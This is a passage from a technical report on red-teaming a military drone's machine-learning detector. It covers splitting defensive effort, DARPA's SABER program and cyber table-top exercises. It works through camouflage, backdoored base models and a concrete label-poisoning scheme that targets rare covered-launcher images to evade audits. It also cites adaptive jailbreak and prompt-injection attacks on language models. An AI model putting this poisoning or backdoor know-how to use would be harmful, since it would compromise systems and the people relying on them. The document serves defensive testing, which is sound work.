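The team's expected loss is smallest, at 1.2, when it puts all its effort into countering camouflage. But an enemy who sees where the effort went will attack the labels instead, and the loss will be 6, five times what the team expected.

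The team can limit the damage by dividing its effort so that both attacks do equal damage. Setting $10(1-x)$ equal to $6x$ gives $x = 0.625$, so 0.625 of the effort goes to camouflage and 0.375 to the labels. Either attack then does 3.75 in damage, and the enemy gains nothing by switching.

| Effort on camouflage | Loss if the enemy keeps to 0.8 and 0.2 | Loss if the enemy picks the worse route |
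|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 1.20 | 6.00 |
| 0.800 | 2.56 | 4.80 |
| 0.625 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 0.500 | 4.60 | 5.00 |

The equalizing split protects against an enemy who reacts, but against one whose habits never change, it loses 3.75 when the team could have lost 1.2. If the team is unsure which kind of enemy it faces, the equalizing split is better when the chance of a reacting enemy is above about 53%, and putting everything into camouflage is better when the chance is lower.

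One of the two main assumptions behind these results is that loss falls in proportion to effort, so that full effort on a route removes the whole loss. If full effort removes only half the loss, the best split puts 0.875 of the effort into camouflage and the loss is 5.625, hardly better than the 6 the team would lose by ignoring the labels. A program whose repairs seldom work therefore gains little from dividing its effort carefully.

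The game also assumes that the enemy sees the split before choosing an attack. Hiding the split helps less than one might expect, because an enemy who knows the two losses can guess how the team reasons. If the team relied on secrecy and put all its effort into camouflage, an enemy who guessed this would attack the labels. The game further assumes that the enemy wants to do as much damage as possible, can carry out only one attack, and finds both equally easy.

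### When a fixed score is good enough

A fixed score is adequate if the enemy can't react before the team scores the attacks again. For example, if recruiting a labeler takes a year and the team re-scores every six months, an enemy that starts recruiting one after the detector is repaired can't use that labeler before the next scoring. It could still use one it had recruited earlier.

Money already spent can have a similar effect. An enemy army that has issued nets to 200 launchers will probably keep hanging them even after a repair to the model has made them less useful, because hanging them costs almost nothing and a new attack would require more spending. The estimate for camouflage can stay the same until the nets wear out or the enemy orders a different pattern.

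Keeping the defender's analysis secret is less dependable. In an example from Brown and Cox, the attacker never sees the analysis but does some research. Attack A has a 30% chance of success, and attack B has a 60% chance. Without protection, a successful attack would kill 1,000,000 people. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. Under the standard analysis, the defender should protect against B alone because it looks better to an attacker.

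But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and the attacker then uses it. Otherwise the attacker falls back on A. Protecting only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting lightly against both saves

$$0.6 \times 800{,}000 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 800{,}000 = 576{,}000$$

If research could move the estimate for B only to 40% or 80%, and the estimate for A only to 25% or 35%, B would still be the better choice in every case, and the simple prediction would be correct. The enemy's research therefore matters to the prediction only if it could change the enemy's choice. An enemy with a captured drone can try dozens of nets on it, but would find it much harder to learn in advance whether false labels will get past the developer's checks.

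More knowledge can also discourage an attacker. If research could reveal whether each attack would work, the attacker would have a 28% chance of learning that both would fail, and would then not attack. A program might therefore announce that it has closed an attack route while saying nothing about the ones it hasn't tested.

### Nets and labels change at different speeds

An enemy can change a net without access to the developer's systems. Suppose, for illustration, that the drone gets a new model every 90 days and the enemy needs 30 days to design, print and distribute a new pattern. If each new model defeats the current net and each new net defeats the current model, the enemy has a working net for 60 days out of every 90. Updating the model every 45 days would cut that share from two thirds to one third, or 15 days out of every 45.

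The enemy also needs to know whether the new camouflage net works. It can find out in an afternoon if it has a captured drone or a good copy of the model. Otherwise, it has to infer this from which of its launchers the other side finds and destroys, which is slow and means losing launchers.

Poisoned labels have no effect until the developer trains a model on them and sends it to the field. If the first attempt fails, a bribed labeler can enter different labels the next day, but the enemy has to wait for another round of training and may never learn why the attempt failed. A backdoor in a base model is even slower to change, because the enemy can't revise the file once the developer has downloaded it. The enemy has to publish a new version and hope that the developer adopts it.

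Poisoning is no less dangerous when the attacker adapts slowly, because discovery is also delayed and wrong labels may stay in the training set through several models. But the slower pace gives the team a natural time to reassess the threat, just before each round of training.

### Evidence from defenses that failed

The best evidence that fixed tests overstate how well a defense works comes from language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined 12 defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads. The researchers used adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defense. These succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most of the defenses' developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

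The original tests, which may have been done carefully, measured how well each defense stopped attacks that people had designed without that defense in mind. The results were accurate for those attacks but poorly predicted how the defenses would perform once attackers adapted to them.

The 90% figure doesn't apply to the drone. An attacker can send a language model thousands of prompts for very little money and see each reply, while an army has to print every net and fly a drone over it. In outdoor trials, RAND also found physical limits, such as altitude, that adjusting a pattern can't remove. The result is still relevant to how the team tests repairs. Retraining largely defeated the reflectors in RAND's radar simulation, but the team would also want to know what happens when the enemy changes the reflectors in response.

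### Attacks become cheaper

Scores can go out of date even if nobody reacts to the tests, because attack tools improve. The UK AI Security Institute's measurements in 2026 show AI systems getting better at cyber attacks. The institute measured capability, not price, but an attacker who can leave more of an intrusion to software needs fewer skilled people and so pays less. The measurements cover conventional intrusion, so they are relevant to a break-in at the labeling platform or the update server, but not to nets or bribes.

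In the two-route game, suppose that intrusion becomes cheaper, so the enemy can make more attempts and the undefended loss through the labels rises from 6 to 10. If the team keeps its old split of effort, the enemy attacks the labels and the team loses 6.25. Dividing the effort equally would cap the loss at 5. The team would make this change only if it looked at the score again, and nothing in its own system would have prompted it to.

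### DARPA's SABER program

*SABER*, a program run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, could measure how fast attackers improve. DARPA wrote on the program's page in 2025 that the operational security risks of battlefield systems with artificial intelligence "remain largely unknown". The program is to build a red team that combines physical attacks, attacks on models, cyber attacks and electronic warfare such as jamming, and to try it on ground and air vehicles that the military could deploy within one to three years.

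*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation by the program's manager (Bastian, 2025), sets out a 24-month schedule with two exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle. In the other, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The red team revises its methods between experiments, so adaptation is therefore part of what the program measures. According to DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* on SABER (2025), the red team also gets different amounts of information about the system, to show how much access matters.

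The program scores the red team's effectiveness as

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

Here $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, and $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack, each scaled to a common range. The weights $\theta$ add up to one. The aim is for $R$ to rise above its first value by 10%, 20% and finally 40% over the nine months.

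An attack can reach the 40% goal without doing any more harm. Suppose the weights are equal, the vehicle keeps 80% of its speed under attack, and time and cost both start at 0.6. Then $R$ is 1.5. If the red team halves the time and the cost, $R$ rises to about 2.14, an increase of 43%, although the vehicle is no slower. This is useful to know because more enemies can afford a cheaper attack, but program staff reading the results would want to see speed, time and cost separately.

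The presentation has two mistakes that would affect anyone who reused the formula. In the drone example, it uses the mission failure rate as the performance under attack, so a better attack would lower the red team's score. It also calls $1/R$ a proxy for security risk, although $1/R$ falls as attacks become cheaper and more damaging.

DARPA awarded contracts in February 2026. HigherGov (2026) lists a $3.9 million contract with BAE Systems that runs through January 2028, and BidPulsar, which republishes government notices, lists one with Lockheed Martin for $4.7 million. Kitware, a software company, announced a $4 million contract to lead the work on physical attacks. If DARPA releases the month-by-month results, other programs could use them to judge how long a score stays valid.

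### Rules for scoring again

A test team can't recalculate scores constantly, so it needs rules for when a score expires. The National Research Council recommended that the Department of Homeland Security set and document thresholds for adding new attacks to its models: a change in a group's intent or capability, a new weakness created by new technology, or an increase in the harm an attack could do. The drone team can use the same triggers and add its own. The times below are invented.

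| Attack | Time the enemy needs to change it | When to score it again |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage | A month | Every three months, with each new model, and whenever a drone goes missing |
| Wrong labels | Until the next round of training | Before each round, and when the labeling firm or platform changes |
| Base model | Until the developer adopts a new version | Before the developer adopts one |
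| Altered update | Days, if someone can get a file signed | After any change to the keys or to the people who can sign |

Fixing a weakness to any one of the four attacks should also prompt a reassessment of the other three, because the enemy may shift effort to them. This is easy to forget because the other three attacks are the same as before, except that they are now more attractive to the enemy.

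The team should attack every repair twice. First the testers repeat the original attack to check that the repair works as the developer claims. Then they learn how the repair works and get time to design a new attack against it. Suppose a camouflage net hides launchers on 50% of passes before the model is retrained and 5% afterward, but a redesigned net hides them on 40%. The score for camouflage should fall by a fifth. A team that repeated only the original attack would cut the score by nine tenths and move its effort to other attacks. The 20 tester-weeks in the plan cover only first tests, so time for the second attack must come from the reserve or a later budget.

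Finally, the team can choose some of its tests at random. At the high ends of the team's ranges, an enemy who knows that the team will test camouflage, the labels and the update can attack through the base model and cause an expected loss of 0.24. If the team always tests the base model instead of the labels, the enemy can attack through the labels and cause an expected loss of 0.25. Suppose the team always tests camouflage and the update but tosses a coin to choose between the labels and the base model, and that every test leads to a complete repair. The labels and the base model are then each open only half the time, so the enemy can cause an expected loss of at most 0.125. The best fixed plan against such an enemy, testing only the labels and the base model, leaves an expected loss of 0.18.

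If the team drew at random from all three plans, with chances of about 0.30, 0.29 and 0.40, the figure would fall further, to about 0.07. But the team would skip camouflage four times in ten, and an army at war is very likely to hide its vehicles whatever the team tests. The coin is better here because it randomizes only the choice that the team couldn't make from the scores.

A coin toss protects the drone only if the enemy has to commit to an attack before learning the result. The team should therefore toss the coin as late as the preparations allow and tell only the people who need to know the result. This works well against attacks that an enemy has to arrange months ahead, such as bribing a labeler or tampering with a base model.

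## Planning against named enemies or against capabilities

A team testing a military machine learning system has to decide whose attacks to imitate. A militia with a few trucks would attack a drone differently from a large state with spies abroad. Defense planners face a similar choice when they decide which forces to buy. In threat-based planning, they prepare for particular opponents and wars, while in capabilities-based planning, they prepare for a wide range of things that any opponent might do.

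### Why the Pentagon stopped planning for two wars

Davis's 2002 RAND study, *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, traces the older method to Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense in the 1960s. Planners picked one or two very demanding wars, worked out what forces those wars would need, and expected the same forces to cope with anything else. Davis calls this a trick, and it worked because the Soviet Union threatened the United States on land, at sea, in the air and in space, so forces built to fight it were useful almost anywhere.

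In the 1990s, planners replaced the Soviet Union with Iraq and North Korea as the enemies in their planning scenario. The new scenario specified warning times and the dates fighting would start. It also assumed larger Iraqi and North Korean forces than either country seemed likely to have. Davis complained that the planning system had begun to treat a scenario meant as an illustration as the war that would happen.

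Davis defined capabilities-based planning as planning under uncertainty for a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces choices. The capabilities are those of one's own forces, although planners identify them by asking what enemies might do. Davis listed 15 possible conflicts and reduced them to seven tasks, such as halting an invasion quickly. He compared the method to designing a helicopter without knowing where it will fly. A designer who has thought about deserts will plan for dust that wears away the blades, even if no customer has mentioned a desert.

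The Department of Defense made this approach central to its 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review, a periodic statement of defense strategy. According to Bennett, Davis and colleagues (2003), the review set six operational goals, including sustaining forces in distant places despite an enemy's efforts to keep them out.

Davis considered "threat-based planning" the wrong name for the alternative to capabilities-based planning, since nobody would spend nearly $400 billion a year insuring against a purely abstract danger. He objected to depending on one or two fixed scenarios. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) likewise blamed the fixed scenarios more than the use of threats. Davis also conceded that serious planning needs the detail of a specific scenario, and that people worry more creatively about an enemy who seems real.

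Davis, Shaver and Beck later found the method incomplete. In *Improving Strategic Planning at the Department of Defense* (2008), they wrote that the department still needed a way to analyze purchases that serve several purposes at once, such as bombers. They also expected planners to have to weigh regional instability against long-term competition in East Asia. The 2018 National Defense Strategy put competition with China and Russia first. Davis's list had already included a Chinese attack on Taiwan and a Russian threat to the Baltic states, so this was less of a reversal than it seems. But once planners know which states worry them most, they can ask intelligence staff much more specific questions.

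### Testing what a particular state is preparing

A test team that uses threat-based planning tests the attacks that a given state is preparing, according to intelligence reports. If that state has ordered printed nets, for example, the testers copy the pattern, hang it on the same type of launcher and fly over similar terrain.

US programs are supposed to take such information from validated threat assessments, which an intelligence organization has reviewed and approved. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E, 2018) told programs to cite the latest Defense Intelligence Agency assessment of computer network operations, along with validated threat documents for their own system. In the briefing *DoD Joint Cyber T&E Policy and Guidance*, Standard and Thomas (2023) said that under forthcoming policy, intelligence relevant to the system would shape the test strategy as the threat changed.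 They called an intelligence liaison critical to the test organization.

An assessment of computer network operations may help with a break-in at the labeling platform, but it wouldn't cover a crew hanging a camouflage net. The drone team should therefore also ask the analysts who study camouflage and decoys, who may work in a different office.

The Department of War notes that table top exercises also help intelligence staff prepare Validated Online Lifecycle Threat reports, which assess threats to individual programs, and can direct analysts toward the areas that participants explored. This feedback is useful, but the team could end up counting the same idea twice. If the team suggests a tampered base model and the next report mentions one, the team should check whether analysts found new evidence or repeated the suggestion.

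### Testing what each grade of attacker could do

In capabilities-based planning, testers instead grade attackers by resources, knowledge and access, then test what each grade could do. The best-known military version is in the Defense Science Board's 2013 report *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*. The board, which advises the Pentagon, sorted attackers into six tiers and described them in pairs.

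| Tiers | What the attackers can do | What the board recommended |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Use known flaws | Ordinary defenses, properly carried out |
| III and IV | Discover new flaws | Further measures, such as limiting the damage |
| V and VI | Create flaws, with years of work and billions of dollars | Deterrence as well, because full defense is impossible |

The board placed only a few countries in the top two tiers, including the United States, China and Russia. It expected strong attackers to try simple methods first, to avoid exposing their best ones. Small US red teams using simple methods and tools from the internet disrupted exercises so badly that organizers typically had to restart without the intrusion. A team that assumes a powerful enemy should therefore still test simple attacks.

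The tiers can also determine what a test should measure. Testers can check whether the defense keeps out an attacker who uses known flaws. If the attacker can create flaws, testers should assume that some attempts will succeed and measure what happens next. The drone team's base-model test therefore starts with a planted backdoor and checks whether it survives training.

An attacker can create a flaw in a machine learning system without spending billions. Poisoning a public image set can cost very little, as the $60 estimate for LAION-400M suggests. Such attackers belong in the top tiers for what they do but near the bottom for what they spend, so the drone team should grade resources, knowledge and access separately.

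### How the Department of War mixes the rules

The Department of War's table top guide starts from capabilities. The exercise is meant to find what an enemy could target to damage the mission, rather than what analysts believe a specific adversary is targeting. The opposing force should propose "adversary-agnostic" attacks and begin with the least sophisticated methods that would work.

The program considers intent again when it chooses its tests. The department wants to use test resources on attacks that are "likely/possible" and could have serious consequences. It explains "likely/possible" as an exploitable weakness plus a threat with both capability and intent. But many attacks are possible without being likely. A team that reads the phrase as "possible" will follow the capability rule, while one that reads it as "likely" will need intelligence about enemies' intentions.

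The department also tells programs to arrange an intelligence briefing on real adversaries, despite the limits of general briefings. If time or intelligence is limited, the opposing force may assume a highly capable attacker with a state's resources, "basic system knowledge, and supply chain access". In an example elsewhere in the guide, the assumed attacker instead has "expert" knowledge of the system.

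Which of these two attackers the team assumes can change the ranking, even if the team has learned nothing new about the enemy. In the drone's invented attack tree, camouflage has a 0.06 chance of working because the enemy has only a 0.30 chance of finding a pattern that fools a similar detector. An expert with a copy of the drone's own model might nearly always find one, which would raise camouflage's chance of working to about 0.20. Supply-chain access has an even larger effect. If the enemy can already tamper with the published base model file, the chance that an attack on the base model works rises from 0.02 to 0.40, and that attack then ranks far above camouflage.

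The team should write down the assumed attacker before scoring anything, then score the attacks again assuming a weaker attacker. It should also give the opposing force only the documents that the assumed attacker could obtain, as the department advises. For example, testers playing a militia shouldn't have the model file.

### The drone's four attacks under each rule

Suppose intelligence staff report that a hostile state has ordered printed nets and approached an employee of the labeling subcontractor, but they have no reports of threats to the base model or the updates. Under the intelligence rule, the team then tests camouflage and the labels, which takes 16 of its 20 weeks. It can add the four-week update test, but only because the test fits in the remaining time.

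For the capability rule, the team grades three possible attackers. These entries, like the reports, are invented.

| Attacker | Resources | Knowledge | Access | Attacks within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local militia | Days, ordinary materials | Has seen the drone overhead | Its own vehicles | Camouflage with a tarpaulin or simple net |
| State-backed hackers | Months, skilled programmers | Public information about the developer | Computers connected to the internet | The above, plus optimized patterns and a tampered base model |
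| A large state's intelligence service | Years, large budget | A captured drone | People inside suppliers | All four attacks |

It makes sense to start by testing the attacks that the weakest attacker could carry out, since stronger attackers can use them too. The camouflage test comes first, then the base model test, and together they take 14 weeks. That leaves too little time for the ten-week label test but enough for the update test.

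| Rule | Tests | Weeks | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Camouflage, labels, update | 20 | Base model |
| Capability | Camouflage, base model, update | 18 | Labels |

The rules give different priorities to the two tests that the scores couldn't separate. The team can check some of the facts behind the capability rule itself. For example, if an engineer finds a serious flaw in the labeling platform's website, the state-backed hackers could change labels without bribing anyone, and testing the labels would become as urgent as testing the base model. Checking the facts behind the intelligence rule would require information from inside a foreign government.

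### What silence from intelligence is worth

The intelligence rule fails when an enemy prepares something that nobody reports. The Defense Science Board gives the example of a Soviet operation that, from the late 1970s, captured every keystroke on 16 electric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad. The United States learned of it only through a tip from a foreign intelligence service. In 2013, the board also judged that US intelligence on powerful states' threats to Pentagon systems was inadequate.

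How much a lack of reports should reassure the team depends on how often intelligence would notice the preparations. Suppose the team initially gives a 20% chance that the enemy is preparing to tamper with the base model. Intelligence staff would report such preparations 30% of the time, and would wrongly report them 5% of the time if there were none. After silence, the chance is

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.70}{0.20 \times 0.70 + 0.80 \times 0.95} \approx 0.16$$

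With these invented numbers, silence lowers the estimate only from 20% to 16%. If intelligence staff would notice the preparations 90% of the time, as they might when an army issues thousands of nets, it would fall to about 3%. A team can therefore reasonably be reassured by a lack of reports about nets, but not about backdoors.

A report changes the estimate much more. With the same 30% and 5% rates, it would raise the chance from 20% to 60%. If false reports occurred 20% of the time instead of 5%, it would raise the chance only to about 27%. Validating reports is worth the delay if it removes many false ones, but a report that arrives after the tests have ended can't change the test plan.

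The intelligence rule can also tie the results too closely to one opponent. The Department of War warns that an exercise set in too specific a real location may produce attacks and outcomes that don't apply elsewhere. For example, a detector that finds one state's nets over that state's farmland may miss another state's nets in a desert.

### When a capable attacker can do everything

The capability rule has the opposite weakness. An intelligence service could carry out all four attacks on the drone, so a team that asks only what the strongest attacker could do can't remove any of them from its list. Testing all four takes 28 weeks.

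Assumptions can have the same effect even when the enemy is weaker. In the Department of War's example exercise, the enemy is guarding a terrorist camp but has some help from a state, prior access to the drone system or its personnel, and an insider at the base. These assumptions help participants explore what could happen after a break-in, but they don't show that the attacks are urgent, because an enemy without the insider or the outside help might be able to carry out very few of them.

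Davis answers that capabilities-based planning includes a budget, so a planner who prepares for everything leaves out part of the method. He lists options, examines how each performs in many circumstances and leaves the final choice to strategic judgment. Relying on judgment is reasonable for a Secretary of Defense, but a test team may want a rule it can apply the same way next year.

Because protecting every system against the strongest attackers was unaffordable, the Defense Science Board suggested giving that level of protection only to a small, separate force for the most critical missions, perhaps 20 aircraft out of hundreds. The drone program could similarly reserve a few drones for missions where a missed launcher would do the most harm. Government staff would label the training images for these drones, and the team would focus on these drones when testing against the strongest attackers.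 However, the program would have to maintain two models, and a backdoor in a shared base model would still affect both.

### A minimum set of tests, with time for reports

A team can combine the rules by testing a minimum set of attacks regardless of what intelligence staff report, and using the remaining time to respond to their findings. The minimum set has to be small enough to leave time for a useful response. If it covered every attack within reach of the militia and the state-backed hackers, testing camouflage and the base model would take 14 weeks. If intelligence staff then warned about the labels, the team would have six weeks left for a ten-week test.

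A better minimum set for the drone is the camouflage and update tests, which are in both rules' plans and take ten weeks together. The other ten weeks are enough for the label test, or for the base-model test plus the two-week outside check of the labels. The team would send intelligence staff its questions about named suppliers at the start, run the minimum set while waiting for answers, and then choose between those two options.

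The estimates above, combined with the middle expected losses from the test budget, show when a report should decide which attack to test. Suppose the enemy uses any attack it prepares, and the same reporting rates apply to the labels and the base model. With no report about either, the expected losses are 0.16 × 0.138 ≈ 0.022 for the labels and 0.16 × 0.126 ≈ 0.020 for the base model. These are nearly equal, so the team can choose by coin toss. If the team receives a report that someone approached a labeler, the expected loss from the labels rises to 0.60 × 0.138 ≈ 0.083, about four times the figure for the base model, and the team should test the labels.

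An enemy who knows this rule could approach a labeler conspicuously to draw testers away from the base model. The team can require a second, independent source before it changes the plan, but it is then more likely to miss a real warning. It can also start the next round of tests with whichever attack it left out.

Testing in regular rounds would also make late reports useful. The Defense Science Board (2024) called for testing and threat assessment to continue through training and operations, instead of testing organized mainly around the purchase of a system. If a drone keeps receiving new models, a report that comes too late for one model could still change the tests for the next.

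## Cyber table top exercises for weapons that contain machine learning

The drone team's ranges, consequence scores and assumed attackers depend on what different people know about the drone, the enemy and the mission. A cyber table top brings those people together to carry out a mission on paper while some of them attack it. The Department of War describes the exercise as cheaper than other mission-based cyber risk assessments and highly effective for deciding what to test. But the department's instructions cover networks, hardware and ordinary software, so a program whose weapon contains machine learning has to adapt them.

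### Three teams and four steps

The control team runs the exercise and recruits everyone else. The operational team includes the system's users, maintainers, defenders and engineers. The opposing force, usually four to eight people, plans the attacks. The Department of War calls the opposing force leader's role the most important in the exercise.

| Step | Usual length | What happens |
|---|---|---|
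| Preparation | 30 to 60 days | The control team chooses which parts of the system to examine and collects documents. The team leaders write the mission, the plan to defeat it and the draft scoring scales. |
| Execution | 3 to 5 days | The teams hear briefings, plan separately, then discuss each attack together. |
| Post-exercise analysis | 30 to 60 days | A smaller group turns the notes into a table of attacks, scores and recommendations. |
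| Reporting | Varies | The control team's leader briefs engineers, testers and senior leaders. |

Describing and debating an attack takes up to 20 minutes on average, so three days with six hours of discussion each leave time for about 54 attacks. The teams cooperate rather than compete. The opposing force asks "what if" questions, and the operators point out when the mission would be easiest to disrupt.

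The analysis usually takes three working meetings of up to three days each, with homework in between. At the first meeting, participants check the notes' description of each attack and list what they still need to find out. At the second, they agree on scores for likelihood and mission impact. At the third, they finish the risk matrices and recommend what to do about each attack. Test planners then receive the whole table, in which each row gives one attack's assumptions, method, expected effect, scores, existing defenses and recommendation.

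In the department's example, a unit uses its only two working drones, out of four, to take turns watching a terrorist camp for 24 hours and film a visiting leader. The opposing force has to prevent useful video without jamming or physically attacking the drones. If an attack grounds one drone, the other might cover only half the day, because each flight takes about seven hours, with at most six of them over the camp, and maintenance can take another five. Participants can work out that effect from the schedule, but not the effect of a detector misidentifying what the drones film while both keep flying.

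The department issued the guide in July 2018 and updated it in September 2021 to match current practice. Version 3.0, from October 2025, aligned it with a forthcoming manual on cyber testing and a new guidebook. Version 3.1, from March 2026, mainly updated names and references. One appendix still mentions a six-phase test process, although the Pentagon briefing *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025) had already announced that a repeating cycle had replaced it.

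### What official guidance says about AI

Version 3.1 of the Department of War's cyber table top guide does not mention artificial intelligence, and its references omit the Department of Defense's guidebook on testing AI, published 13 months earlier. In July 2025, Standard listed an online Appendix M to the cyber guidebook, on testing systems that contain AI, as due that August. The table top guide refers to several of the cyber guidebook's other appendices but not Appendix M. A program should ask the Pentagon's developmental test office for Appendix M before designing its exercise.

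The Department of Defense's undated web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the methods and tools for assessing such systems as still emerging. The table top process can be tailored, so the changes suggested below are allowed, but they are not official guidance.

The US Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between government agencies and companies, held a table top exercise on AI in June 2024. Participants rehearsed responding to an incident and did not rank attacks for testing. A weapons program needs both rehearsal and ranking exercises. The drone team could use a rehearsal to decide who would ground the drones if someone found poisoned labels, who would choose an older model to restore, and who would warn other programs that use the same labeling firm.

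### Preparing to attack a detector

The Department of War's lists of suggested participants include testers, maintainers, logistics specialists and supply chain experts, but not data scientists or labeling managers. Smith and colleagues' red-team method covers a model's cyber vulnerabilities, gaps in its performance, and adversarial machine learning, which includes attacks such as evasion and poisoning. An opposing force of only penetration testers might cover just the cyber vulnerabilities. The opposing force also needs someone who has attacked machine learning models, and the operational team needs the data scientist who trained the weapon's model.

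The labeling manager knows who can change a label and when, but inviting the manager to the whole exercise is risky. The manager would learn which attacks worry the team, and the enemy may have bribed someone at the manager's firm. The department also suggests holding the exercise at the Secret level while the sensitivity of the findings is uncertain, and the manager may lack the clearance to attend. The control team could instead interview the manager during preparation and have a government data specialist answer questions about the labeling process at the exercise.

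The department's minimum briefing on a system covers its software, connections, maintenance and defenses. For the drone, each item needs an addition.

| Item in the standard briefing | Addition for the detector |
|---|---|
| Hardware and software versions | The base model's version and a history of every model the drone has flown |
| Key dependencies | The image collector, labeling subcontractor and labeling platform |
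| Maintenance and updates | Dates of each round of training and the people who approve a new model |
| Known vulnerabilities | Recall and false alarms by vehicle type, light and weather |
| System protections | Label audits, records of label changes and the signature check on updates |

The control team also has to state that camouflage is in scope. The department defines a cyberspace attack as an action taken "in and through cyberspace", and hanging a net on a launcher doesn't fit that definition. A strict reading would exclude camouflage, which the drone team ranked as the most likely attack in wartime.

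The drones in the example fly at 20,000 feet over a camp at 10,000 feet, but the printed patches in RAND's trials stopped working above roughly 100 feet. The opposing force shouldn't assume that a printed pattern would work there, and should include plain canvas as well. The example also assumes clear skies, so the drone team should play the mission in fog and at dusk too, when the detector already misses more vehicles and an attack would be harder to notice.

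Poisoning needs a much longer scenario than the example mission, which lasts about 25 hours and starts with the opposing force already having some access to the system. For a label attack, a scenario that short would skip the months in which someone could have caught the wrong labels. The department allows scenarios that last months, so the drone team could start eight months before the flight, when the labels come back. The developer would train the model six months before the flight, hold acceptance trials four months before and send the model to the drones one month before. At each date, the group would ask who could notice the attack and what they would see.

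The opposing force also has to describe the effects of its attacks more precisely. In the example, one of its aims is to make sensors less effective. For a detector, it should state which vehicles the attack affects, the recall on those vehicles before and after the attack, and whether the detector would keep missing the same vehicle on repeated looks.

### Playing an attack on the labels

Suppose the drone team keeps the schedule of the example mission but replaces the visiting leader with a missile launcher that the drones must report. The attack and its numbers are invented.

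The opposing force writes the attack in two rows, because the Department of War separates gaining access from affecting the mission. In each row's code, M is the opposing force's mission (1 is to gain access and 4 is to deceive), A is the attack and V is the variant. In row M1A1V1, an intruder breaks into the labeling platform. In row M4A1V1, the intruder changes the labels on 500 of the 10,000 launcher images to "civilian truck".

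The data scientist objects that the other 9,500 images would still have the right label, so the model would probably learn to recognize launchers anyway. Someone on the opposing force then asks which launcher images are rare. According to the interview with the labeling manager, only 400 show a launcher under canvas. The opposing force proposes a new variant, M4A1V2, in which the intruder changes 300 of those 400 labels. This takes fewer changes than the original attack but mislabels three quarters of the images of covered launchers. On the day of the mission, the enemy could then keep the model from recognizing a launcher by covering it with canvas.

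Exchanges like this justify the expense of bringing people together. Neither the opposing force nor the data scientist had thought of the second variant on their own, and it depends on a fact that only the labeling manager knew.

The data scientist guesses that recall on covered launchers would fall from 0.80 to between 0.10 and 0.50. If covered launchers make up 4% of the launchers in the developer's test set, recall over all launchers would drop from 0.90 to 0.872 at worst. The developer could easily mistake that drop for the ordinary difference between two rounds of training.

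The control team next asks several operators, separately and in writing, what they would see and whether they would report it. The detector would show the launcher as a civilian truck, and trucks visit the camp every day. Most write that they would move on to the next vehicle, but one writes that she would look at the video first. People are poor judges of what they would notice, so the control team could also show the operators recorded video with some wrong labels and count how many of those labels they catch.

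Operators might also notice a pattern over several weeks. If misses are independent, a detector that normally finds 80% of covered launchers will miss three in a row less than 1% of the time, so three confirmed misses in a row would justify reporting a problem. But operators learn of a miss only when another source finds the launcher. If other sources find one in four of the missed launchers, the drones will have missed about 12, on average, by the time operators know of three.

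Standard calls for cyber tests to cover what happens after an attack begins, including whether the system detects the anomaly, finds its cause, reports it and recovers. The label attack would make each of these steps difficult. The drone wouldn't log a fault, because every part of it would be working. Even after someone discovered the wrong labels, the developer couldn't choose a safe older model to restore without knowing when the intruder changed them.

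### From the analysis meetings to a test

At the first working meeting, the group lists two open questions: whether the platform records label changes made after review, and how much the 300 wrong labels would hurt the detector. Before the second meeting, the data scientist changes the 300 labels in a copy of the training data and trains a smaller version of the detector on it. Someone outside the labeling platform has labeled 100 other images of covered launchers for the trial. The model trained on the changed labels finds 22 of the launchers, while one trained on the original labels finds 79.

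With 100 images, the 95% interval for the altered model's recall is about 0.15 to 0.31, much narrower than the data scientist's guess of 0.10 to 0.50. The interval accounts only for variation in which images were chosen, so the data scientist should also train each version several times to see how much the results vary between runs. The trial doesn't measure the chance that an intruder can get into the platform.

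At the second meeting, the group then gives the effect a 4 for likelihood, because the effect works once the labels are wrong, and gives the break-in a 2. If the group lowers the effect's score because access is difficult, it should record the original score beside the new one. A new flaw in the platform's website would immediately change the score for the break-in, but not the result of the trial.

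Standard uses an emergency-vehicle system to show how to keep such judgments separate. It rates each way into the system once for technical feasibility and once for threat. The USB ports score 1 for feasibility because they are disabled and filled with epoxy, but 4 for threat because the adversary is skilled at attacks through portable media. Averaging the two scores would make these unusable ports look like a moderate problem.

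At the third meeting, the group recommends a repair and a test. The repair is to audit rare kinds of image separately. An auditor who checks 600 of the 50,000 training images at random will find only about four of the 300 altered labels, mixed in with honest mistakes. If the auditor instead checks 20 of the 400 images of covered launchers, which takes less than an hour, about 15 will have the wrong label.

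The recommendation to test has to be specific enough for someone who wasn't at the exercise to follow. It could read: "With an intruder already on the labeling platform, alter 300 labels on covered launchers. Find out whether the developer's checks catch the changes before training. If they don't, measure how many covered launchers the full detector misses in three looks, compared with a detector trained on the original labels." The department warns that testers can't use a result if the ways into the system don't match its real design, so the team also has to confirm that an intruder on this platform could change labels after review.

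This test is narrower than the original ten-week label test because it covers one kind of launcher and a single number of wrong labels. If it takes less time, the team could use the remaining weeks for the base model.

### Dominant voices, absent experts and imagined effects

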